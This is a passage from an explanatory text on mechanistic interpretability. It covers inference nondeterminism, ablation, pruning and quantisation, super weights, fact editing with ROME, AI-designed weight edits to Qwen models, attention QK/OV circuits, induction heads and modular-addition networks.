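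Thinking Machines tested this with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for each token. The researchers gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

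The two continuations must have had almost the same probability at that point, or such small rounding errors couldn't have changed which was more probable. Once one token differs, the model predicts the next tokens from a different text, so the answers can diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that this is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the chain of reasoning and affect accuracy. The number and type of GPUs can also change the answer.

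When Thinking Machines replaced the usual routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new routines and 42 with a better one. DeepSeek has since built fixed-order routines for both training and running its V4 models, and it reports little loss of speed. One reason it gives for using them is debugging. An engineer who changes something and sees a different output can rule out the order of the additions as the cause.

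## What happens to predictions when parameters are changed?

Researchers often test what a part of a network contributes by removing it and running the network again. They call this ablation, and usually do it by setting the part's weights or output to zero.

After the text "A B", half of C's logit in the 33-parameter network comes from the single neuron. Removing the neuron lowers the logits for A, B and C from 1.881, 2.119 and 4.000 to 0.881, 1.119 and 2.000. The softmax turns the new logits into probabilities of 18.8%, 23.8% and 57.4%, so C's probability drops from about 79% to 57%. If C does come next, the loss rises from 0.24 to 0.55 nats.

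The loss depends on which token came next. KL divergence compares the two distributions directly:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

P is the original distribution and Q is the distribution after the change. If they are identical, the result is 0. For the missing neuron, the terms for A, B and C are −0.065, −0.082 and 0.246, which add up to 0.10 nats.

Other ablations in the same network have smaller effects. Setting the 2 in the query matrix W_Q to zero makes the head attend equally to A and B, but the probability of C only falls to 76.6%, and the KL divergence is 0.016 nats. On the text "B B", removing that weight changes nothing, because the head already attends equally to both tokens. A single text is therefore a poor test of a weight's importance, so researchers usually average the effect over many texts.

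### Pruning and rounding

Most papers on damaged models report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

Pruning means permanently setting many weights to zero. How much a weight contributes depends on its input activations as well as its own size. A weight of 0.1 that usually multiplies activations around 50 contributes about 5, while a weight of 2 that usually multiplies activations around 0.1 contributes only about 0.2. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun et al. therefore introduce Wanda, a method that multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input activations and removes the weights with the lowest products in each row. Wanda needs no retraining. When it removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B,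 a model Meta released in 2023, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26. Removing the smallest half of the weights, regardless of their inputs, raised it to 17.29.

The increase to 7.26 corresponds to about 0.25 nats of extra loss, so the missing half contributed something. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which 30–50% of weights could be removed without retraining, but performance collapsed when removal passed a threshold.

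The remaining weights are also stored more precisely than necessary. Quantisation rounds them to a small set of values. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit number has 16. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Sixteen evenly spaced values are then 0.013 apart, which is fine enough for most purposes. If the group also contains a single weight of 2, the sixteen values must cover −0.1 to 2 and are 0.14 apart, so all the ordinary weights round to either −0.1 or 0.04. Much quantisation research is about preventing outliers from causing this loss of precision.

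One remedy is to divide the weights into small groups, each with its own scale. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, the experts' weights take 4 bits each, and every 32 share an 8-bit scale, which comes to 4.25 bits per weight. The file with all 117 billion parameters is about 65 gigabytes, compared with 234 at 16 bits each. OpenAI included the rounding in the later stages of training so the model could adjust to it. Rounding a model to 4 bits only after training tends to do more damage.

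### How many bits a parameter stores

If 4 bits are nearly enough for a weight, a parameter probably can't hold much more than 4 bits of information. John Morris and colleagues measured the limit in 2025 by training small transformers on random tokens. Random tokens have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by memorising them.

The researchers used a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. A model that has memorised nothing gives each token a probability of 1/2,048, so its loss is log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits per token. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 1 bit, and the researchers count the other 10 bits as memorised. They added up the memorised bits over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with more data. The total grew with the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each sequence of 64 tokens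 contained 704 bits, so a model with a million parameters could memorise the equivalent of about 5,100 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers only raised the capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the birth dates, employers and other details contained. Reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, while 100 exposures gave about 1 bit. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits lost nothing, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Their figure is lower than that of Morris and colleagues partly because it counts facts learned from differently worded texts rather than exact sequences.

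At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-2 small could memorise about 56 megabytes. The 3.6 bits is an average over all 124 million parameters, so a given parameter may not hold 3.6 bits of its own that someone could look up.

### One weight in seven billion

Some parameters matter far more than the average. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a single weight in LLaMA-7B whose removal destroys the model's ability to write. They call it a super weight. It is in the output matrix of an early MLP layer and connects neuron 7003 to entry 3968 of the residual stream. Thousands of other outliers, some of them larger, matter much less:

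| LLaMA-7B | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Removing the weight generally shifts probability to very common tokens, such as "the", commas and full stops.

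The activation of neuron 7003 is unusually large. The super weight amplifies it further and adds the result to one entry of the residual stream, where it stays the same size through the later layers. Removing the weight shrinks this resulting activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect predictions in some other way.

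Later work connects such activations to attention. A head's attention shares must sum to one even when no earlier token is useful, and many heads then give most of their attention to the first token, which is called an attention sink. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), one layer suddenly amplifies the first token's vector, which becomes nearly the same in every text. The token's keys also become nearly constant, and attention sinks appear in the following layers. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces the amplification in Llama-2-7B to neuron 7890, which reacts to the first token and writes mainly to a few entries of the stream, including 2533. Yu and colleagues had listed 7890 and 2533 as the coordinates of that model's super weight.

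If this is right, the super weight supplies a constant that many heads use when they have nothing to retrieve, so one number can be indispensable without containing any particular knowledge about English. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites supporting evidence from 2024 that models with explicit bias parameters for attention didn't develop these huge activations. The link between super weights and attention sinks isn't settled, though. Wesel (2025) notes in *Language models are getting harder to kill* that Yu and colleagues considered the two unrelated, but Wesel found that removing the super weights of Qwen3-MoE reduced attention to the first token.

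Changing other single parameters can do similar damage. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that resetting one normalisation parameter in LLaMA2-13B to its initial value raised perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224. Giving every token in the model's vocabulary the same probability would have produced a lower perplexity of 32,000. Resetting the parameter at the same position in another layer had no such effect.

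It's less clear how many models have a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues removed the weights Yu's team had listed and confirmed the collapse in all five models they tried. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they removed the largest weights they could find, with no measurable effect. They conclude that super weights aren't universal, but the second test is weak because a super weight need not be the largest weight. The one in LLaMA-7B isn't, and Yu's team found it by looking for spikes in the activations.

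Wesel used activation spikes to search mixture-of-experts models for super weights, and found true ones only in Qwen3-MoE, one in each of three experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified the same three experts as critical. The other models also had spikes, but they still produced coherent text when Wesel removed the weights that seemed responsible. Wesel suggests that training usually spreads the work over many experts, so no single weight becomes indispensable.

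A weight can be important to a model's predictions and still be a poor one to adjust. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them. Accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 61% to about 25%, the same as random guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy to 64%.

### Editing a fact

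Removing weights shows that predictions depend on them. A stricter test is to change the weights so that one chosen prediction changes and the others stay the same. Researchers first tried this on a large scale on predictions about facts.

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP layer works like a lookup table, with each neuron's input weights as a key and its output weights as a value. Unlike in an ordinary lookup table, many keys match partly, and the layer adds up their values. The researchers collected the texts that most activated each of 160 neurons in a 16-layer model, and human readers found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the pattern was often a particular last word, and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows.

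In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. They gave the model a prompt about the Space Needle and added noise to the embeddings of that name, which lowered the probability of "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations in one place at a time. The probability recovered most in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the name. They concluded that these layers retrieve facts about the subject, and designed an editing method called ROME to change what the layers return.

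ROME treats the whole output matrix W of one MLP layer as a memory. The layer's neuron activations for "Space Needle" form the key k, and the matrix returns the value Wk. An optimisation finds a value v that would make the model predict the new answer, say "Paris". In simplified form, the edit is

W ← W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

where a column of numbers times a row (kᵀ) gives a matrix. Suppose W has the rows (0.5, 1) and (−2, 0), the key is (1, 2), and the layer should return (2.5, 3) instead of (2.5, −2). The formula adds (1, 2) to the second row, making it (−1, 2), and the key now gives (2.5, 3). A second key at right angles to the first, (2, −1), still gives (0, −4) as before. But a key that overlaps with the first, such as (1, 0), gives (0.5, −1) instead of (0.5, −2). An edit can therefore alter other facts whose keys point in a similar direction. ROME reduces this by allowing for the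 directions in which ordinary keys point, and a later method, AlphaEdit, restricts the change to directions that the keys of the protected facts don't use.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME also made the new answer more probable than the old one for about 96% of reworded prompts. A successor, MEMIT, spread the change over several layers and edited up to 10,000 facts at once in models with 6 and 20 billion parameters.

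These results are weaker evidence than they seemed that the facts were in the layers the team had identified. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that, for a given fact, the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked just as well in layers where restoring the activations had done little. This makes sense, because later layers can outweigh earlier ones in the residual stream, so an edit can override a fact in a layer where the model never stored it. A successful edit shows that the changed weights can control the answer, but not that they contained the fact.

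The success rates have also dropped. In 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues showed that standard tests had given the edited model the correct beginning of the answer as it produced the rest. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, success fell from over 95% to 38.5%, and the editing methods failed badly after 1,000 consecutive edits.

Edits can also target a whole ability instead of a single fact. *SCALPEL* (2026) uses small additions to the weights to suppress common-sense reasoning in six models, including Llama-3.2-1B and GLM-4-9B. Accuracy on common-sense reasoning fell in all six, by varying amounts, while perplexity and overall ability hardly changed. As with ROME, this doesn't prove that the ability was located in the edited weights.

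### Editing 0.016% of a small model

In November 2026, an edit designed by a language model attracted wide attention. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked GPT-6 Astra to make Alibaba's small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without training it. (Other experiments in the post tested whether Astra could read networks from their weights.) Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and accuracy on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Scores also rose in two other tests, as Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports:

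| | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row shows that the original model usually got stuck repeating itself until it reached the 32,768-token limit, without ever giving an answer. Its developers warn about this problem in the model's documentation.

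Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, went through Astra's logs and describes how it found the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one productive and one repetitive in each, and ran them through Qwen. The difference between the average residual streams of the two kinds gave a direction u, which it scaled to length 1. Each neuron's output weights w point partly along u, by the amount u · w. Astra changed the output weights of selected neurons with the rule

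w ← w − 6 (u · w) u

so a neuron that used to write 0.2 in the direction of repetition now writes −1.0. It applied this to 64 neurons in each of two layers. Every neuron has 1,024 output weights, which gives the 131,072.

In an earlier trial, Astra removed the direction u from every neuron in the two layers, and accuracy on practice problems rose from about 9% to 33%. Removing a random direction instead gave 12.5%. The choice of direction clearly mattered, and the choice of neurons mattered less. Barry used a standard optimisation method to find another edit with the same u. This edit changed only 16,291 weights and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

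The change to each matrix is a column times a row, as in ROME. It adds u to the residual stream in an amount that depends on how active the edited neurons are. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (2026), ZhiW and three colleagues at UC San Diego point out that this is a form of activation steering, an existing technique in which researchers push a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. In their view, Astra behaved like a clever researcher using known methods. Franzen counts 158 turns of conversation, 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours for the search, including 4.7 hours of waiting during an outage.

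In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude had the same number of practice runs but also received summaries of Qwen's activations. It raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1% with a different edit, which changed 6,144 weights, none of them in the middle layers. The edit made Qwen less likely to produce the token "Wait", which it kept repeating, and more likely to produce the marker that ends its reasoning. The edit also multiplied the parameters of the final normalisation by 0.68.

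That last change multiplies every logit by 0.68, which has much the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.88. Kundu therefore tested the rescaled normalisation alone. It gave 20.9% on MATH-500, and a factor of 0.6, from Claude's shorter runs, gave 22.1%. So about a third of the gain in maths, and nearly all of the gain in following instructions, came from something a user can do with the temperature setting. Astra's edit didn't include this rescaling, but Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) note in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that its gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

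Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, objects that the edit removes an obstacle but adds no mathematical ability, which Takehi and colleagues acknowledge. Kundu's measurements support this. The unedited model finished fewer than 7% of its answers on MATH-500, all of them correct. After Claude's edit, it finished about two thirds, 85% of them correct. Both teams also tried the procedure on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Gemma's MATH-500 score went from 6.8% to 7.7% at best with Astra, and from 9.2% to 8.3% with Claude's edit, a drop small enough to be chance.

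## What can be learned by multiplying the weight matrices together?

If we hold the attention patterns and the states of the neurons fixed, we can multiply together all the matrices along one route through a transformer to get a single matrix that describes how the start of the route affects its end. These products are often easier to interpret than the original matrices, in which many individual entries have no fixed meaning.

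### Different weights, same predictions

Leaving out the division by √d_k, an attention score is the dot product of a query W_Q x and a key W_K y, where x is the vector at the current position and y the vector at an earlier one. We can rearrange it so that the two matrices stand next to each other:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

Now suppose we multiply both matrices by the same rotation matrix R. Rotating and then rotating back changes nothing, so RᵀR is the identity matrix and cancels:

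(R W_Q)ᵀ (R W_K) = W_Qᵀ RᵀR W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

In the 33-parameter network, W_Q has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and W_K is the identity. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives W_Q the rows (0, 1.41) and (0, 1.41), and W_K the rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). The query for B becomes (1.41, 1.41) and the keys for A and B become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), but the scores are still 2 and 0. The rotation changes both matrices but not the product W_Qᵀ W_K, which has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0).

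Tran, Bui and colleagues explain in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) that multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, leaves a head's output unchanged if a matching change to W_K cancels it. The simplest case is doubling one and halving the other. The same applies to W_V and W_O. A 2025 proof shows that, with rare exceptions, the only other way to change the weights of attention without rotary positions and keep its output the same is to reorder the heads. In GPT-2 small, each head has queries of length 64, so the invertible matrix has 64² = 4,096 entries. That many numbers per head are therefore undetermined in W_Q and W_K together, and another 4,096 in W_V and W_O.

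MLP weights can be changed in fewer ways than query and key weights without affecting the model's predictions. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list two changes that leave a ReLU layer's function the same: reordering the neurons, and scaling a neuron's input weights and bias up and its output weights down by the same factor. Mixing neurons by a rotation would generally change the predictions, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. So it makes sense to ask what an individual neuron does, but not an individual entry of a query.

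The residual stream can be rotated too, if the model uses RMSNorm. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it so that the rotations cancel, once RMSNorm's parameters γ have been multiplied into the matrices that follow them. A rotation could spread even the super weight in LLaMA-7B over the 4,096 output weights of its neuron, leaving no single dominant entry, without changing the model's predictions.

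Methods that compare individual entries or vectors can therefore give different answers for two sets of weights that compute the same function. If we double W_Q and halve W_K, the gradients for W_Q halve and those for W_K double. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) identifies the products as what stays the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by using the angles between keys to choose which ones to drop from the cache. These angles can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function, so KeyDiff can drop different keys.

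### What rotary positions change

Rotary positions put another matrix between W_Q and W_K. It rotates each pair of entries by an angle that depends on the distance τ between the two tokens:

score = xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K y

An arbitrary rotation of W_Q and W_K no longer cancels, because R(τ) sits between them. Tran and colleagues prove that the only changes that still cancel are rotating and scaling each pair of coordinates separately. Any invertible change to the value matrix can still be cancelled in the output matrix, because no position matrix comes between them.

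*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts how many numbers remain undetermined in the queries and keys when several heads also share keys. Each layer of K2-Horizon's 32B model has 8 × 128 = 1,024 of them, while ordinary attention with the same 64 heads would have 64 × 128², or about a million. *GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for rotations that make weights easier to round, but leaves the query and key matrices alone because they have so little freedom left to suppress outliers.

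The entries of W_Q and W_K are therefore better determined in current models than in GPT-2, but their product is harder to use because there is a different matrix for every distance between tokens, rather than a single matrix W_Qᵀ W_K.

### From token to logit

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method that uses these matrix products to interpret models. They studied transformers with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers, and at first they ignored normalisation.

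The residual stream is a sum, so a later part of the model receives the output of each earlier part directly, whatever lies between them. We find the direct effect of one neuron on another by taking the dot product of the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. If these are (1, 2) and (3, −1), the result is 1. Elhage and colleagues call such a product a virtual weight. It acts like a connection between the two neurons, although it isn't stored in the file.

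The shortest route from a token to a logit skips all the layers. It runs through the embedding matrix E and the unembedding matrix U, and their product E Uᵀ has a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. For the 33-parameter network, it is:

| Current token | Logit for A | Logit for B | Logit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

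The row for B equals the contribution of B's embedding in the earlier calculation. In a model with no layers, this table would be the whole model, and it could at best match how often each token follows each other token. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models the table helps with pairs that no general grammatical rule would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

For GPT-2 small, the table would have 50,257² entries, or about 2.5 billion, all calculated from 38.6 million parameters. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for E and U, which makes the table symmetric. "Obama" after "Barack" gets the same score as "Barack" after "Obama", so the difference between the two predictions has to come from the layers.

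### QK and OV products

Each attention head has four matrices, but they affect the predictions only through two products. The QK product, W_Qᵀ W_K, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV product, W_O W_V, determines what it adds to the stream when it attends to a position. Combining them with E and U turns both into tables of tokens:

QK table = E W_Qᵀ W_K Eᵀ  OV table = E (W_O W_V)ᵀ Uᵀ

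In the 33-parameter network, the QK table has a 2 wherever the current token is B or C and the attended token is A or C, and a 0 everywhere else. The OV table is the same as the direct table above, because W_V and W_O are identity matrices. For the text "A B", the softmax turned the scores 2 and 0 into shares of 0.881 and 0.119. We can now get the logits, apart from the neuron's contribution, by adding up rows of the two tables:

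(0, 1, 1) + 0.881 × (1, 0, 1) + 0.119 × (0, 1, 1) = (0.881, 1.119, 2)

A one-layer model without MLPs therefore consists of the direct table and two tables per head. Each head's tables encode patterns of three tokens: an earlier token, the current one and the next. For example, one head in Elhage and colleagues' models had learned to predict "nes" after "K" when "Israel" came earlier in the text, because the two tokens begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Most heads mainly copied earlier tokens, by attending to one that could plausibly come next and raising its logit. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model did this.

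The tables also explain some mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the QK table connects "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV table connects "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but no single table relates all three tokens.

Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but there are too many entries for anyone to keep in mind.

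### Predicting the tables from the training text

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derive formulas that predict the weights early in training from statistics of the text alone.

The simplest case is the matrix that produces the logits. If all weights start at zero, the model gives each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a probability of 1/V. Training then raises the entries for pairs of tokens that follow each other more often than this and lowers the others. The first step adds an amount to the entry for tokens i and j that is proportional to

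P(i) · P(j after i) − P(i)/V

where P(i) is how often i occurs in the text. The value and query-key matrices start to change a little later. Their formulas combine this table with a second one, which records how often each token appears anywhere earlier in another's context. One of the combinations measures how interchangeable two tokens are, by comparing which tokens tend to come before them.

The proof covers only the start of training, but in experiments the formulas continued to match the learned weights after that. The residual stream of the model in the proof has a separate dimension for every token, whereas ordinary models have to fit tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand dimensions or fewer.

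### Induction heads

With two layers, one head can use the output of another. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and has occurred earlier. The model has now reached another "D" and has to predict "urs".

1. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. At the first "urs", it adds information to the residual stream that the previous token was "D".
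2. A head in the second layer computes a key for each position. Its key matrix picks out the information that the first head added, so the key at "urs" represents "D".
3. At the current position, the second head computes a query that represents the current token, which is also "D". The query matches the key at "urs", so the head gives most of its attention to that position.
4. The second head's OV product copies the token at the attended position, which raises the logit of "urs".

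One layer isn't enough for this, because the keys in the first layer contain no information about the previous token. In the weights, the match in step 3 comes from a product of matrices from both heads:

E W_Q²ᵀ W_K² W_O¹ W_V¹ Eᵀ

The numbers 1 and 2 show which head each matrix belongs to. The product is another table of tokens, with a row for the current token and a column for the token before the attended position. If the explanation is right, the table should have high values where the row and column are the same token. Elhage and colleagues summarised the tables with their eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when a table maps tokens to themselves. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both this table and the OV table. These heads also continued repeated sequences of random tokens, which knowledge of English does not help predict.

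The team later found a bug in the software behind their diagram of how heads combine. The corrected diagram has the same main connection, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the real mechanism was more complicated than the four steps, even in this small model.

### Twenty-three trillion paths

The same approach gets out of hand in deeper models. Suppose that a model of GPT-2 small's size had no MLP layers, and that its attention patterns were fixed. At each of its 12 layers, a path from a token to the logits can pass through one of 12 heads or skip the layer, which makes 13 possibilities. The number of paths is

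13¹² = 23,298,085,122,481

or about 23 trillion. Only one of them is the direct path, 144 pass through a single head and 9,504 through two. More than three quarters pass through at least 11 heads. Each path has its own OV table with 2.5 billion entries.

Most of these paths may hardly matter. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model by fixing the attention patterns, running the model several times and limiting how many heads information could pass through. Paths through two heads reduced the loss very little compared with paths through one. They expected the longer paths to matter more in larger models, where a chain of heads could, for example, find the subject of the previous clause.

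The count also leaves out how the attention patterns arise. A head in the twelfth layer computes each score from a query and a key, and 13¹¹ paths lead to each of these two vectors. A single head's scores therefore involve about 3 × 10²⁴ pairs of paths.

### Where multiplication stops

Three parts of a real transformer don't fit into a fixed product of matrices. Normalisation causes the least trouble. Subtracting the mean and applying γ and β are fixed operations, so they can go into the neighbouring matrices. Dividing by the standard deviation can't, because the standard deviation depends on the text. This division scales everything that enters a layer by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which of two paths into that layer is larger. But paths through different layers are divided by different numbers, which makes them hard to compare.

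The second problem is that attention patterns depend on the whole text. The tables contain the first layer's scores for every pair of tokens, but the share of attention each token gets also depends on the other tokens in the text. In later layers, the scores themselves depend on what earlier heads have added to the stream. Holding the patterns fixed therefore gives an exact account only for the text they came from.

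MLP layers are the largest obstacle, since they hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer's layers. A product of matrices can show which tokens raise or lower a neuron's input, and what the neuron adds to the logits when active. It can't show whether the neuron will be active, because that depends on the sum of all its inputs. If we fixed every neuron's state for one text and also counted paths through single neurons, GPT-2 small would have about 10⁵⁵ paths.

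Elhage and colleagues had little success with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work. Later researchers made more progress with networks that learn a single, well-defined task.

### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 parameters to add two numbers modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has four heads, 512 neurons and no normalisation. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those quickly, but began to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

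The trained network treats numbers as angles. Its embedding represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k, the frequency, is the number of turns around the circle as a goes from 0 to 113. The attention and MLP layers then use the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, each possible answer c gets a logit made up of terms like cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.

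With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At frequency k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 is 112/113 of a turn away from the right one, so its cosine is 0.998 instead of 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.99. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the sum of their cosines has a clear peak only at the right answer.

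Much of this is visible in the weights. The researchers wrote the columns of the embedding matrix as sums of waves and found that only six frequencies were sizable, five of which the rest of the network uses. They also multiplied the unembedding matrix by the output matrix of the MLP layer, which gives a 113 × 512 table of each neuron's effect on each answer. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the table with an error below 0.55%.

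To work out what the neurons compute, however, the researchers ran the network on every possible pair. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity. Ablations supported this explanation. When the researchers kept only the five frequencies in the logits, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability.

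### Clocks and pizzas

An algorithm recovered from one network may not be the one another network uses, even for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention mostly used the method above, which the researchers call the Clock. Networks with constant attention, which averages the two numbers' vectors, learned another method, the Pizza.

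On a 12-hour clock face, the average of the points for 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, which is half of their sum. The average of 10 and 10 lies at 10, exactly opposite 4, and 10 + 10 is also 8 on this clock. So all pairs that add up to 8 have their average on the same line through the centre, and the MLP layer has to find out which line it is. This fails for opposite numbers. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre itself, and so is that of 2 and 8, though the sums differ. The formula for the logits therefore has an extra factor, which shrinks to zero for opposite numbers:

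Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))  Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in the embeddings of a constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula 75%. Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it abruptly from one method to the other, and some networks used several versions at once. *The Clock and the Pizza* tries every input to establish what the MLP layer computes. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) also explains how the layer's neurons compute it, by treating their sum as an approximation to an integral.

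Researchers disagree about whether these are really two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one general method, in which groups of neurons each narrow down the possible answers and the network combines the results. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, compares hundreds of trained networks, studying all the neurons for a frequency together. It concludes that networks with constant and ordinary attention use the same algorithm and equivalent representations. If this is right, networks that look different neuron by neuron can be alike at a higher level, but someone who starts from the weights still has to find that level.

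The choice of mathematics also affects how simple a network's algorithm looks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo 113 do so by adding exponents. This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, the embedding needs only a few frequencies, as it does for addition. Earlier analysis used the wrong set of waves, so the networks seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition.

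Large language models may also do arithmetic differently from these small networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a study of Llama-3.1-8B by Feucht and colleagues. To answer questions about months and weekdays, such as which day comes five days after Wednesday, the model reused the circuit it uses to add ordinary decimal numbers. The researchers had expected it to use special representations for these questions because months and weekdays repeat.

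### MLP layers designed for multiplication

Another option is to change the MLP layer so that its weights are easier to analyse. Pearce and colleagues did this in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). A bilinear MLP is the gated MLP of current models without its SiLU curve:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Each neuron multiplies two dot products, so its output is a sum of products of two input entries. For any direction in the layer's output, we can add up these products over all the neurons and collect them in a single symmetric matrix Q. The output in that direction is then

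xᵀ Q x = λ₁ (e₁ · x)² + λ₂ (e₂ · x)² + …

where the vectors e are the eigenvectors of Q and the numbers λ are its eigenvalues. Suppose a neuron multiplies the first input entry by the second. The formula turns x₁x₂ into ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The neuron's output is positive when the two entries have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. This follows from the weights alone, for every possible input.

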